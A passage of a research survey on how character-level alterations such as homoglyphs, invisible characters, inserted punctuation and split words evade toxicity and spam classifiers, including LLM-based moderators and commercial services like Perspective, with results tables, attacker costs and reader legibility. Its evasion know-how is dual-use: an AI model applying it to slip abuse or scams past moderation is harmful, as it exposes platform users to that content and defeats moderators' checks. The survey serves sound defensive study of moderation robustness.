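*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's tests of eight alterations on a system that screens text for generative AI products. The system first looks up labelled examples that resemble the incoming text, half of them safe and half unsafe. It then gives the text and the examples to a fine-tuned version of Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, which answers "safe" or "unsafe".

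Chen and colleagues compared Class-RAG with two other classifiers: a Llama 3 model of the same size that gets no examples, and WPIE, a small four-layer model that Meta had pre-trained on moderation data. They used three datasets:

- CoPro, which also supplied the training data for Class-RAG and the Llama 3 classifier.
- I2P++, which combines unsafe prompts for image generators with ordinary photo captions that the researchers assumed were safe.
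- UD, a smaller set that the researchers think resembles CoPro.

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, not accuracies. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of unsafe texts in the dataset, so the same score can be poor on one dataset and respectable on another.

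In the table, the I2P++ and UD columns are for Class-RAG with eight reference examples.

| Alteration | WPIE on CoPro | Llama 3 on CoPro | Class-RAG on CoPro | Class-RAG on I2P++ | Class-RAG on UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.839 | 0.991 |
| Punctuation inserted | 0.563 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.943 |
| Similar characters | 0.738 | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.540 | 0.960 |
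| Whitespace inserted | 0.748 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.673 | 0.979 |
| Words split | 0.885 | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.724 | 0.984 |
| Typing errors | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.779 | 0.987 |
| Words merged | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.856 | 0.993 |
| Text added in front | 0.980 | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.854 | 0.992 |
| Capital letters | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.993 |

Inserted punctuation had no effect on Class-RAG's score on CoPro but more than halved its score on I2P++, probably because the punctuation made the lookup return less relevant reference examples. Class-RAG depended heavily on relevant examples on I2P++, scoring only 0.377 on the unaltered texts without any. Eight examples raised that score by 0.462, but raised the score on punctuated texts by only 0.127, from 0.227 to 0.354. On UD, Class-RAG already scored 0.959 without examples, so a poor lookup could do little harm.

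Replacing letters with similar characters lowered the performance of every model in the table. In the researchers' illustration, a pair of square brackets replaces the letter o, so these were not true homoglyphs. The results therefore apply more to visible, playful spellings than to substitutions like a Cyrillic о.

Small differences in score mean little here. For example, writing the I2P++ texts in capitals raised Class-RAG's score from 0.839 to 0.870, though there is no obvious reason why capitals should make unsafe text easier to recognise.

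### Newer and larger models

Meta's results suggest that newer models help against some alterations but not others. Inserted punctuation cut WPIE's score to 0.563 but barely affected Llama 3. With lookalike characters, Llama 3 did slightly worse than WPIE.

Large language models can often read a word even when the tokenizer breaks it up. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school-level maths problems in which every character was a separate token. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Splitting words is a much bigger problem for small models, and moderation classifiers are often small because they have to be fast and cheap to run.

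Added characters did more harm than splitting alone. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible variation selector after every character, and to 2.2% with three. The accuracy of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that works through problems step by step, fell less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three. Visible characters such as asterisks generally did more damage than invisible ones.

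These alterations were extreme, and the models were solving maths problems rather than moderating content, but the results suggest why some models cope. Qwen3-30B often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With one insertion per character and its "thinking" mode off, it got 49.6% of the problems right when it tried to do this, compared with 33% when it didn't. A moderation model may not be able to write out a clean version first. Class-RAG, for example, outputs a single token, which keeps it fast.

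Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested 12 language models as moderators, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They asked each model to give Chinese texts one of four labels, two of which, hostile and abusive, counted as harmful.

The researchers altered the characters in two ways. Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, and the first method writes these parts side by side, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The second replaces the character with similar shapes from a different script, such as the Japanese カロ. This is close to a homoglyph attack, except that two characters replace one.

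Across 176,916 comparisons between an original text and an altered version, the alterations raised the models' miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and their false-alarm rate on acceptable texts by 4.7 points. The alterations therefore did more than make texts look harmless. When the researchers altered both the key words and the rest of the text, the miss rate rose by 12.5 points. Warning the models about disguised characters helped only slightly.

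The models kept only 75.7% of their originally correct decisions, but overall accuracy fell by 5.0 points because some wrong decisions became right. On a smaller, balanced set of texts, the models labelled about 65% of the originals correctly. At that rate, out of every 100 texts, about 49 of the 65 correct decisions would stay correct, and about 11 of the 35 wrong ones would have to become correct for accuracy to end at 60%. Many of the decisions were evidently borderline. The human annotators also often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

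The study did not include older classifiers, so it can't show how far the gap has narrowed. Its 6.1-point rise in missed texts is not directly comparable with the 75% loss on IBM's classifier, because Wang and colleagues made fixed alterations, whereas Boucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging ones.

### Random and optimised edits

A search keeps the best of many attempts, which can make a fairly resistant classifier look weak. If a random alteration has a 1% chance of getting a particular sentence past a classifier, a sender who tries once will nearly always fail. With 350 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 97%. Differential evolution should do better than random attempts because it builds on the ones that came closest to succeeding.

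Boucher and colleagues' search program succeeded almost as often when it received only RoBERTa's chosen answer (79.6% at best) as when it also received the probabilities (80.0% at best). Hiding the probabilities from users would therefore give little protection against someone who can make enough attempts.

Random edits can also succeed without a search, but may need many more changes. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced random letters with homoglyphs in machine-written texts and tested them on a RoBERTa detector. The detector correctly identified every unaltered text as machine-written.

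| Letters replaced | Average number per text | Texts that got past | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Replacements beyond 15% had almost no further effect, and the detector still caught 59% of the texts. The average score nearly matched the share of texts caught (0.868 and 87%, for example, or 0.682 and 68%). The simplest explanation is that individual scores either stayed near 1 or fell to nearly 0. If so, lowering the threshold would have recovered few of the missed texts.

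A sender can also alter the words most likely to trigger a filter, without a search or luck. Wang and colleagues compared changes to these key words with a similar number of changes to the surrounding text. The models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when the key words changed and 81.6% when only the surrounding text did. Targeting the key words helped, but less than one might expect. This may be specific to large language models, which use the whole sentence. Changes to the surrounding text would not affect a keyword list.

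### Differences from a working platform

The choice of texts can matter as much as the alteration. In the toy spam filter, suppose an alteration always lowers the total, z, by 1, and the threshold is 0.5. If a message starts at z = 0.2, its score drops from 0.55 to 0.31 and it gets through. If it starts at z = 4, its score drops only from 0.98 to 0.95, and the filter still catches it. The same alteration would succeed far more often in a dataset full of borderline messages. A success rate is easier to interpret if researchers also report the original scores.

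Some experiments, including Eger and Benz's in Zéroe, altered the harmless texts too, and Chen and colleagues altered their whole test sets. On a real platform, most harmless messages arrive unaltered. If an alteration lowered every score by the same amount, a test that altered everything would show no loss in AUROC, because toxic comments would still rank above harmless ones. But the platform would miss some toxic comments, because its threshold would not have changed. Such a test could also understate how well a classifier would do on the platform, because the classifier might learn to treat odd characters as suspicious, which helps only if harmless messages rarely contain them.

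The classifier in these experiments also works alone, whereas a platform may clean the text first, limit how often an account can post, consider the account's history and let users report what the software missed. A site that suspends an account after ten rejected posts would usually stop a search like that of Boucher and colleagues long before the 350th version.

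## What readers tolerate and what the attack costs the sender

A sender who can't try hundreds of versions has to alter a message once and post it without knowing whether it will get past the classifier. This takes almost no skill, but it is hard to change enough characters to mislead the classifier while the intended reader still understands the message.

### Restoring altered sentences

For *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students to type out the original versions of altered English sentences. All six had native or near-native English. Each condition had 60 to 120 sentences, and a program chose replacements in one of three ways:

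- It put a simple accent on 40% or 80% of the letters.
- It replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the characters with variants that Unicode's official names list under the same letter.
- It replaced the same shares with characters that merely looked similar as images.

Simple accents made almost no difference. The participants restored 75% of the accented sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. They made slightly more errors per character in the accented sentences, but these happened to contain more quotation marks, which people often copied wrongly.

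In the other two conditions, errors rose as the program altered more characters. Even with 80% altered, the participants correctly restored at least 93% of characters on average. At 93%, a five-letter word would be fully correct only about 70% of the time if the errors fell at random (0.93⁵). Errors probably cluster in a few difficult words, so the true share is likely higher.

The image-based replacements were the hardest to read. Some looked more like a different letter, such as b in place of h, and this method also altered digits and punctuation. Altered numbers were especially hard to read, presumably because the rest of a sentence helps a reader guess a letter but not a digit. A scam that depends on a phone number therefore leaves the sender less room to alter characters than an insult does.

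For Zéroe, Eger and Benz relied on earlier research into how people read rather than testing readers themselves. They included fully shuffled words for completeness, though they did not expect people to read them well. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) later tested readers on a slightly modified version of the benchmark. Each of 27 crowdworkers saw three examples and was then asked to restore about 60 sentences. The test used 40 sentences from each of nine alteration settings and 40 from an unaltered control, and four people restored each sentence.

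The task took 43.9 minutes on average, or about 44 seconds per sentence including typing. The crowdworkers struggled with fully shuffled words and made quite a few copying mistakes even in the unaltered sentences. Native and non-native speakers did about equally well, but only seven participants were non-native, so the test could have missed a difference.

Heavy alteration could keep readers from recovering the message. After two rounds of random changes, one participant reconstructed a sentence that began "China gives US regulators access" as "hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder".

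Restoring every letter is harder than getting the gist, so these tests probably underestimate how much a sender can alter an insult and still be understood. But the crowdworkers were paid to concentrate, and someone scrolling through comments may not spend 44 seconds on one sentence.

### Judging legibility

*Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can read altered words at all. The researchers showed 150 crowdworkers pairs of altered versions of the same word, without the original, and collected 30,320 judgements. The crowdworkers chose the more legible version, or answered that both were legible or that neither was. The replacement characters came from more than 100 scripts.

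The number of replaced letters predicted legibility poorly. A simple statistical model that used this number and the distance between the altered word and the original matched the researchers' own judgements only 56.7% of the time. The perturbation budget in a laboratory experiment is therefore little help in judging whether people could still read the text.

People also disagreed with one another. In the part of the dataset where three people judged each pair, all three gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs and two agreed for another 43.6%. The researchers chose many borderline words, so agreement would probably be higher for typical alterations. The surrounding words also help readers of a real message.

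Many experiments keep text readable by changing only one or two characters, but Seth and colleagues point out that a real sender doesn't need to be that strict. Typographic changes that go beyond single characters can also stay readable. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report that people recognised the harmful content more than 86% of the time, in attacks that needed only an ordinary account and three test submissions.

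A sender can still alter a text too much. Wang and colleagues note that people can no longer read some altered Chinese characters consistently. A moderation system that passes such a text may not have made an error, because the text may no longer convey the harmful message.

### The effort each alteration asks of the reader

The alterations differ greatly in how much work they leave to the reader.

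| Alteration | Effort for the reader | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | None | A few fonts may display it |
| Close homoglyph | Almost none | Some fonts draw the two letters differently |
| Accented letter | Slight | Readers notice it |
| Looser lookalike | Grows with the number of changes | Some resemble a different letter |
| Punctuation or space inside a word | Grows with the number of insertions | Readers lose track of where words begin and end |

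In ten five-letter words, one full stop inside each word gives the reader ten marks to skip, while one in every gap between letters gives 40. Spaces in every gap are harder to read than full stops because spaces also separate words, so the reader has to work out which ones to ignore.

In Eger and Benz's test, a few inserted symbols barely affected the toxicity classifier, and its performance dropped sharply only when the program altered most of the words. A sender who adds enough visible symbols to mislead a similar classifier may also lose some readers.

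Invisible characters largely avoid the trade-off. Boucher and colleagues point out that a sender can keep adding them without changing how the text looks. The sender can so alter every word without working out which words matter. However, adding more invisible characters achieves nothing if the software deletes them.

How much effort readers will tolerate also depends on the purpose of the message. An insult is still insulting when it is full of stray punctuation, but a message that pretends to come from a bank has to look normal, so visible alterations may give the scam away even if every word is readable. Invisible characters and close homoglyphs suit such messages much better.

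A screen reader speaks text aloud from the stored characters, so an alteration that sighted readers can't see might make a word sound wrong.

### What the sender needs

Keller and colleagues call an attacker who knows nothing about the model and changes the text without feedback "blind". They consider this the most realistic kind of attacker on forums and social media.

A blind edit also takes few resources. Replacing words with synonyms automatically requires a dictionary or a language model, but putting a full stop inside a word requires only a keyboard. Invisible characters and letters from other scripts are less familiar but still require no programming.

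The table compares a blind edit with two kinds of optimised attack. A gradient attack uses the model's internal values to calculate which edits would change its output the most.

| Requirement | Blind edit | Search, as in *Bad Characters* | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | None | Its outputs | Its internals, or those of a similar model |
| Test submissions per message | None | About 350 | None, if the attacker has a copy |
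| Training a model | No | No | Sometimes, to make a substitute |
| Programming | No | Yes, or someone else's code | Yes, or someone else's code |

Boucher and colleagues ran their search on a cluster of machines with graphics processors. Against IBM's classifier, it took an average of 18 seconds for each toxic sentence and tried about 350 versions, or about 20 a second. Posting that many versions on a forum at one a minute would take almost six hours.

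Searches can also cost money. When Boucher and colleagues attacked paid translation services from Google and Microsoft, they used only 20 sentences and cut the search from ten rounds to three because of the expense. Altered sentences that worked on one service also tended to work on the other, so an attacker may be able to avoid some of this cost by searching on a free model and submitting only the result to the target. This is less likely to succeed if the free model and the target clean or split text differently.

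Whether a search is worth the effort depends on how many messages the sender wants to deliver. Suppose a blind edit takes ten seconds and gets past the filter one time in four. Each delivered message then takes 40 seconds of work on average. A program that takes 20 hours to write and always succeeds would save time only after 1,800 delivered messages. These numbers are invented, and free code would change the calculation, but they show why a spammer might write a program, while a person with one insult to post has little reason to.

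### What real attackers choose

Security researchers see the same preference for low-effort methods outside text moderation. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real cases of optimised attacks on machine learning and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures.

The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing samples and passed them to human experts. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the system's training data. Among a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers had known for decades and that still worked.

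This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The sample contained pages the system was unsure about. A successful optimised attack might have made the system confident that a page was harmless, which would have kept that page out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

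The more recent *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

The number of test submissions is an incomplete measure of the time and effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few submissions as possible. The winning team needed 320 but was the last to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and finished first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation program. This supports the idea that attackers can do without machine-learning expertise, but these teams were not beginners.

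Researchers rarely measure how much money or effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a monetary cost, and none measured the human effort.

They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that use repeated testing, and relatively few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which action triggered the response. These obstacles make it much harder to search for an edit that works. A blind edit doesn't need feedback, but it still has to get past every layer.

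Varying the attack may be a bulk sender's main expense. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that criminals find it harder and more expensive to build a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common pattern than to optimise an attack. A spammer who makes the same alteration in every message leaves such a pattern.

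### What the sender gives up

A blind edit fails more often than an optimised one, but this matters less to a spammer than to someone with a single target. If one message in ten gets through, a spammer who sends 10,000 still reaches 1,000 people, while a person who wants to insult one particular user will usually fail on the first try.

The sender may not know why an attempt failed. If a platform strips invisible characters from new posts, the classifier receives the original message, but the text looks the same to the sender whether or not the characters were removed.

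Altered text is also harder to find. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues showed in *Boosting Big Brother* that unusual encodings can disrupt indexing and searching on Google and Bing. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a study of disguised authorship, cites earlier work in which plagiarism detectors and other character-matching programs found no similarity between a text and a copy with lookalike letters.

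Altered characters are a serious drawback for a sender who wants people to find a product or follow a hashtag, since a hashtag with one Cyrillic letter may lead to a different page or to nothing. An altered web address may not work when a reader copies it, so the sender may have to leave the address unaltered, even though it is the most recognisable part of a spam message. A reader who shares the message by retyping it will usually type ordinary letters, which the filter can read.

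Other senders benefit when their text is hard to find by searching. Boucher and colleagues give the example of a dishonest company that alters characters in its financial filings so that analysts' search engines miss bad news. Someone who posts abuse may also be glad if moderators can't find it with a keyword search.

Altering a message can also make it easier to detect. A zero-width space in the middle of an English word has few innocent explanations, so a platform can search for messages that contain one. And because the message has to stay readable, the target, other users and human moderators can still report it.

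## Outside tests of commercial moderation services

Commercial moderation services keep their tokenizers and cleaning rules private, so outside testers have to infer from the output how a service handles altered characters. Researchers have often tested Google's Perspective API, partly because it is free. Results from before 2025 are not reliable evidence of how these services behave now, because Google has replaced Perspective's model since the earliest tests and other companies may have changed theirs without announcing it.

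### Perspective in 2017

Google developed Perspective with Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. Perspective's demonstration website let anyone type in a phrase and see a toxicity score. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered the insulting words in nine of the site's sample phrases (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017).

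| Alteration | Phrases | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop inside each insulting word | 5 | 80–91% | 2–15% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 1 | 89% | 17% |
| One letter doubled | 1 | 84% | 20% |
| Doubled letters and a full stop | 1 | 80% | 17% |
| Spaces between all the letters | 1 | 79% | 17% |

The average score for the nine phrases fell from 85% to 14%. Every phrase started at 79% or higher and ended at 20% or lower, so all of them would have fallen below almost any threshold a site was likely to use.

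The nine phrases don't show how often such an edit would have worked, because the attack consisted of trying different edits until the score fell. Hosseini and colleagues also report that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words. But an edit that lowered the score of one phrase usually did the same for other phrases that contained the same word.

Two other results suggest why a single full stop had such a large effect. Most random or misspelled words scored 34%, as would be expected if the model turned them all into the same unknown token. Perspective's scores also depended little on how words combined. When the researchers added "not" to the nine phrases, so that they denied the insult, the scores still averaged 76%. A model that relies this heavily on single words has little other evidence of an insult if it can't recognise the insulting word.

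In 2021, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of tests that each check one skill of a hate-speech classifier, including the ability to handle unusual spellings. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) summarises the HateCheck results for Perspective. The service had fewer problems than the open models tested, but it still made errors on negation, slurs reclaimed by the targeted group, and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech). The summary does not list spelling among the main problems, which may indicate progress since 2017, but it gives no scores for the spelling tests.

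### Zero-width characters in 2021

After testing their own sentiment models, Pajola and Conti submitted the 1,094 hateful tweets to 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They altered the negative words in the same two ways as before. The table shows median scores for the two toxicity services and the four sentiment services. Higher scores mean more toxic or more negative text.

| Service | Original | One character per word | One in every gap |
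|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective (toxicity) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator (toxicity) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend (sentiment) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language (sentiment) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding (sentiment) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics (sentiment) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

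*Fall of Giants* counts a service as vulnerable if its results changed at all. By that standard, 11 of the 12 services were vulnerable, and only Amazon Comprehend was unaffected. Pajola and Conti consider eight of the 11 heavily affected. They consider the other three, the two toxicity services and Amazon's translation service, fairly resistant.

Results also varied between services from the same company. With a zero-width character in every gap, Microsoft's toxicity score was still 0.86, while its sentiment score for the same tweets fell to 0.05. A customer would therefore have learned little about one service by testing the other.

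The median Perspective score was 0.95 for the original tweets and 0.84 for the copies with one character per word. A site with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore have stopped at least half of the originals but let through at least half of the altered copies. With a threshold of 0.8, it would still have stopped at least half of the altered copies.

Pajola and Conti suspect that both toxicity services worked on characters rather than whole words, since such services have to cope with misspellings. They also suspect that the services may have discarded unrecognised items. Neither service can have discarded every zero-width character before scoring, because inserting them changed the scores. The researchers switched on the autocorrect option in Microsoft's service, which may have repaired words with one added character more often than words with several.

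The translation services matter for moderation because moderators may use them to read comments in foreign languages. In one example, Google Translate turned an English threat with hidden characters into the Italian for "I love you". The researchers scored how similar the translations of the original and altered tweets were, with 1 meaning identical. With one character per word, the median score was 1.0 for Amazon and IBM, 0.63 for Google and 0.47 for Microsoft. With one in every gap, it fell to 0.83 for Amazon, 0.58 for IBM, 0.40 for Google and 0.34 for Microsoft.

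Pajola and Conti told all four companies about the weakness when they submitted the paper, so some of these services may have changed soon afterwards.

### *Bad Characters* and Perspective

Boucher and colleagues also tested Perspective, using the same search program as for IBM's open classifier but with 50 toxic sentences instead of 250. Boucher's thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), plots the results without giving exact percentages. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions all reduced the share of toxic sentences that Perspective detected, and the share fell further as the program made more changes. Invisible characters had no effect.

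The last result doesn't necessarily contradict *Fall of Giants*, because the two studies measured different things. Boucher and colleagues counted how many sentences Perspective still classed as toxic, whereas Pajola and Conti reported the scores themselves. If the cut-off for "toxic" is 0.5, for example, a sentence whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.84 still counts as toxic. Boucher and colleagues also inserted at most five invisible characters, while Pajola and Conti altered every negative word.

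In a test of 50 sentences, each sentence accounts for two percentage points. If Perspective detected half of them, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. A sample of this size is enough to show a large effect but not to rank three alterations that perform similarly.

Perspective's usual limit of one request a second makes large searches slow. Testing 50 sentences with four kinds of alteration and five budgets would take about four days if each combination required about 350 versions. A test that submits each altered text only once can cover far more texts in the same time.

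### Google, Baidu and Huawei in 2023

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) took that approach with Perspective and the moderation services of two Chinese companies, Baidu and Huawei. The "MT" in the name stands for metamorphic testing, a way to find software errors without a list of correct answers. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, and counts any change in the output as an error. The researchers altered toxic texts in ways they had seen in real messages, and counted an error if a service then labelled a text as harmless.

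For each collection of texts, the researchers picked the 20 words most typical of toxic messages and altered them wherever they appeared. They did not use feedback from the service to improve their edits, so the results show what a sender might achieve without testing a message first.

For each service, the researchers first removed the texts it missed even without an alteration. Baidu flagged only 280 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages, and Huawei flagged 288. Perspective did much better on abuse, flagging 1,306 of 1,633 texts.

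The table shows the error finding rates for abuse and spam. Perspective has no spam category. The researchers evidently tested it on English texts and the other two services on Chinese ones.

| Alteration | Google, abuse | Baidu, abuse | Huawei, abuse | Baidu, spam | Huawei, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike character | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% | 51.0% | 75.7% |
| Character split into lookalike parts | 30.9% | 16.3% | 52.7% | 49.3% | 81.3% |
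| Punctuation inserted | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary letter or character inserted | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Asterisk in place of a character | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 47.2% | 58.1% |
| Characters swapped | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| Space inserted | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word abbreviated | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% | 52.2% | 82.5% |

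The paper's headline maximum rates are 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. The Google and Huawei figures come from abbreviations, which replace words with their initials and so are not character-level attacks. Baidu's 51% comes from lookalike characters in spam, although abbreviations reached 52.2%. The highest rates for character-level attacks are 72.7% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 81.3% for Huawei.

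A high evasion rate also has to be considered together with how much the service caught before the text was altered. Baidu flagged 28% of the unaltered spam, and lookalike characters got about half of that through, so it would have caught only about 14% of the spam with lookalikes. On a platform that relied on Baidu alone, most spam would have got through unaltered.

The services differed most clearly on inserted punctuation and spaces, which got more than half of the abusive texts past Perspective but almost none past Baidu or Huawei. Wang, Huang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent that describes removing unusual characters, such as asterisks and percent signs, before classification. This would restore a word with an inserted mark, but not one in which an asterisk had replaced a character. Replacing characters with asterisks did work against Baidu.

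Chinese probably helps as well, because it normally has no spaces between words. A service can therefore delete spaces with little risk, which it can't do in English.

Lookalikes had the lowest rate of any alteration for abuse on Perspective, even though the common cleaning steps leave homoglyphs in place. This may be because the researchers replaced a letter only if a program judged the lookalike similar enough, so some words may have changed very little. The lookalikes also came from the Greek and German alphabets, and a service can easily convert a German ä to a plain a.

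The pattern on Perspective was also different for sexual messages. Punctuation got only 9.2% of them through and spaces 8.3%, while lookalikes got 36.9% through and splitting letters into lookalike parts 51.6%. The test used only 168 messages, but that is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such large gaps. An operator who tests a service on insults therefore can't assume that the same alterations will get the most messages through in another category.

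Two people rated 100 altered sentences for each type of alteration. Across all types, the average was 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for how likely a real user would be to write that way. One type could still have scored poorly. Abbreviations are the most doubtful, because a reader may not be able to guess a word from its first letter.

### Five services in 2024

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues ran a much larger test of hate-speech detection, sending about five million requests to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Amazon Comprehend and Google's Natural Language text moderation.

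The researchers did not alter spellings themselves, but their analysis of the services' mistakes gives some idea of how often spelling mattered. Two of them read a random sample of the hateful texts that each service had missed and assigned each text a likely reason for the miss.

| Reason for the miss | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variation | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
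| Hate expressed indirectly | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Target named in an unusual way | 15% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

Spelling accounted for only around 15 of the 1,086 misses. The misses came from two collections, one of which consists largely of machine-generated sentences, and deliberate misspellings may have been rare in both. The low count therefore does not mean that the services could read altered words.

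Someone who insults a group indirectly may not need to alter any characters to avoid detection. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in the machine-generated collection, which expresses hate mostly without slurs, but only 20.9% in a collection of longer comments with more explicit hate.

Perspective's errors came partly from the cut-off score for labelling a text hateful, rather than from the model. Perspective labelled only 61.6% of the machine-generated texts correctly, but it had an 82.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the hateful texts, and some increase in false flags would have been acceptable because Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts.

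### Altered text in 2025 and 2026

A service can also fail to return a score. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) replaced letters in toxic words with other Unicode characters and submitted the results to Perspective. For some heavily altered texts, Perspective returned a message that it needed more training data to work in that language. The alteration then succeeds if the platform publishes comments that have no score, even though the service never judged the text harmless, and backfires if the platform holds such comments for a moderator.

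Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison of services by type of alteration, in *ContiGuard*. They altered comments from a large public collection in nine ways and tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and seven open detectors on 1,294 texts for each alteration. The table shows accuracy on the six alterations that change characters, for the two commercial services and two versions of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier from Unitary.

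| Alteration | Perspective | OpenAI | Detoxify, original | Detoxify, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation inserted | 77.2% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Characters repeated | 64.6% | 52.2% | 63.8% | 58.5% |
| Characters swapped | 70.5% | 61.1% | 61.9% | 56.4% |
| Characters removed | 60.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| Lookalike characters | 64.8% | 50.8% | 57.0% | 82.5% |
| Characters masked with symbols | 63.3% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
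| Average of the six | 66.8% | 57.7% | 60.2% | 62.3% |

Perspective classified about 87% of the unaltered versions correctly, and OpenAI's service about 84%. On altered texts, the paper reports similar averages of 64.7% and 62.5%, but these include three alterations that add or replace whole words. OpenAI's service did well on two of those, so its average hides how much worse it did when only characters changed.

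Accuracy here counts both missed toxic texts and wrongly flagged harmless texts as errors. The researchers started with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, so a detector that called everything harmless would score about 50%. OpenAI's 50.8% for lookalikes is therefore very poor. The service caught fewer than 2% of the toxic texts if it flagged no harmless ones, and more if it flagged some.

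These figures overstate how often the alterations would work in practice. Kang and colleagues tested the services only on altered texts that had already got past other detectors, including a version of Llama 3, and a text that fools one detector is more likely than average to fool another.

GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI, was 85.8% accurate on the unaltered comments and 69.5% accurate on the altered ones. It was 80.1% accurate on a separate collection of disguised comments written by real people. Kang and colleagues describe the alterations in that collection as milder, which may partly explain the higher score, though the collections differ in other ways. Both commercial services were less accurate than GPT-4o mini on the altered comments, so a general language model may be a reasonable replacement for a dedicated classifier, even though alterations still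 reduce its accuracy.

In the table, Multilingual Detoxify scored 82.5% on lookalikes, about 25 points above the original version, but did no better than the original on anything else. A likely reason for the gain is that its tokenizer cleans the text. The multilingual version builds on XLM-R, a language model whose tokenizer uses SentencePiece. By default, SentencePiece converts the decorative Latin letters that Unicode includes for mathematics into ordinary ones. If those letters made up a large share of the lookalikes, the model would often have received the original word.

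Perspective did best on inserted punctuation, which had cut its scores to 15% or lower in 2017. Its newer byte-based model should help with inserted marks. The results are hard to compare over time, though, because Hosseini and colleagues reported scores, Wang, Huang and colleagues reported error finding rates on text that Perspective had already flagged, and Kang and colleagues reported accuracy on texts chosen for their difficulty. Measuring how much the service had improved would require submitting the same texts to each version.

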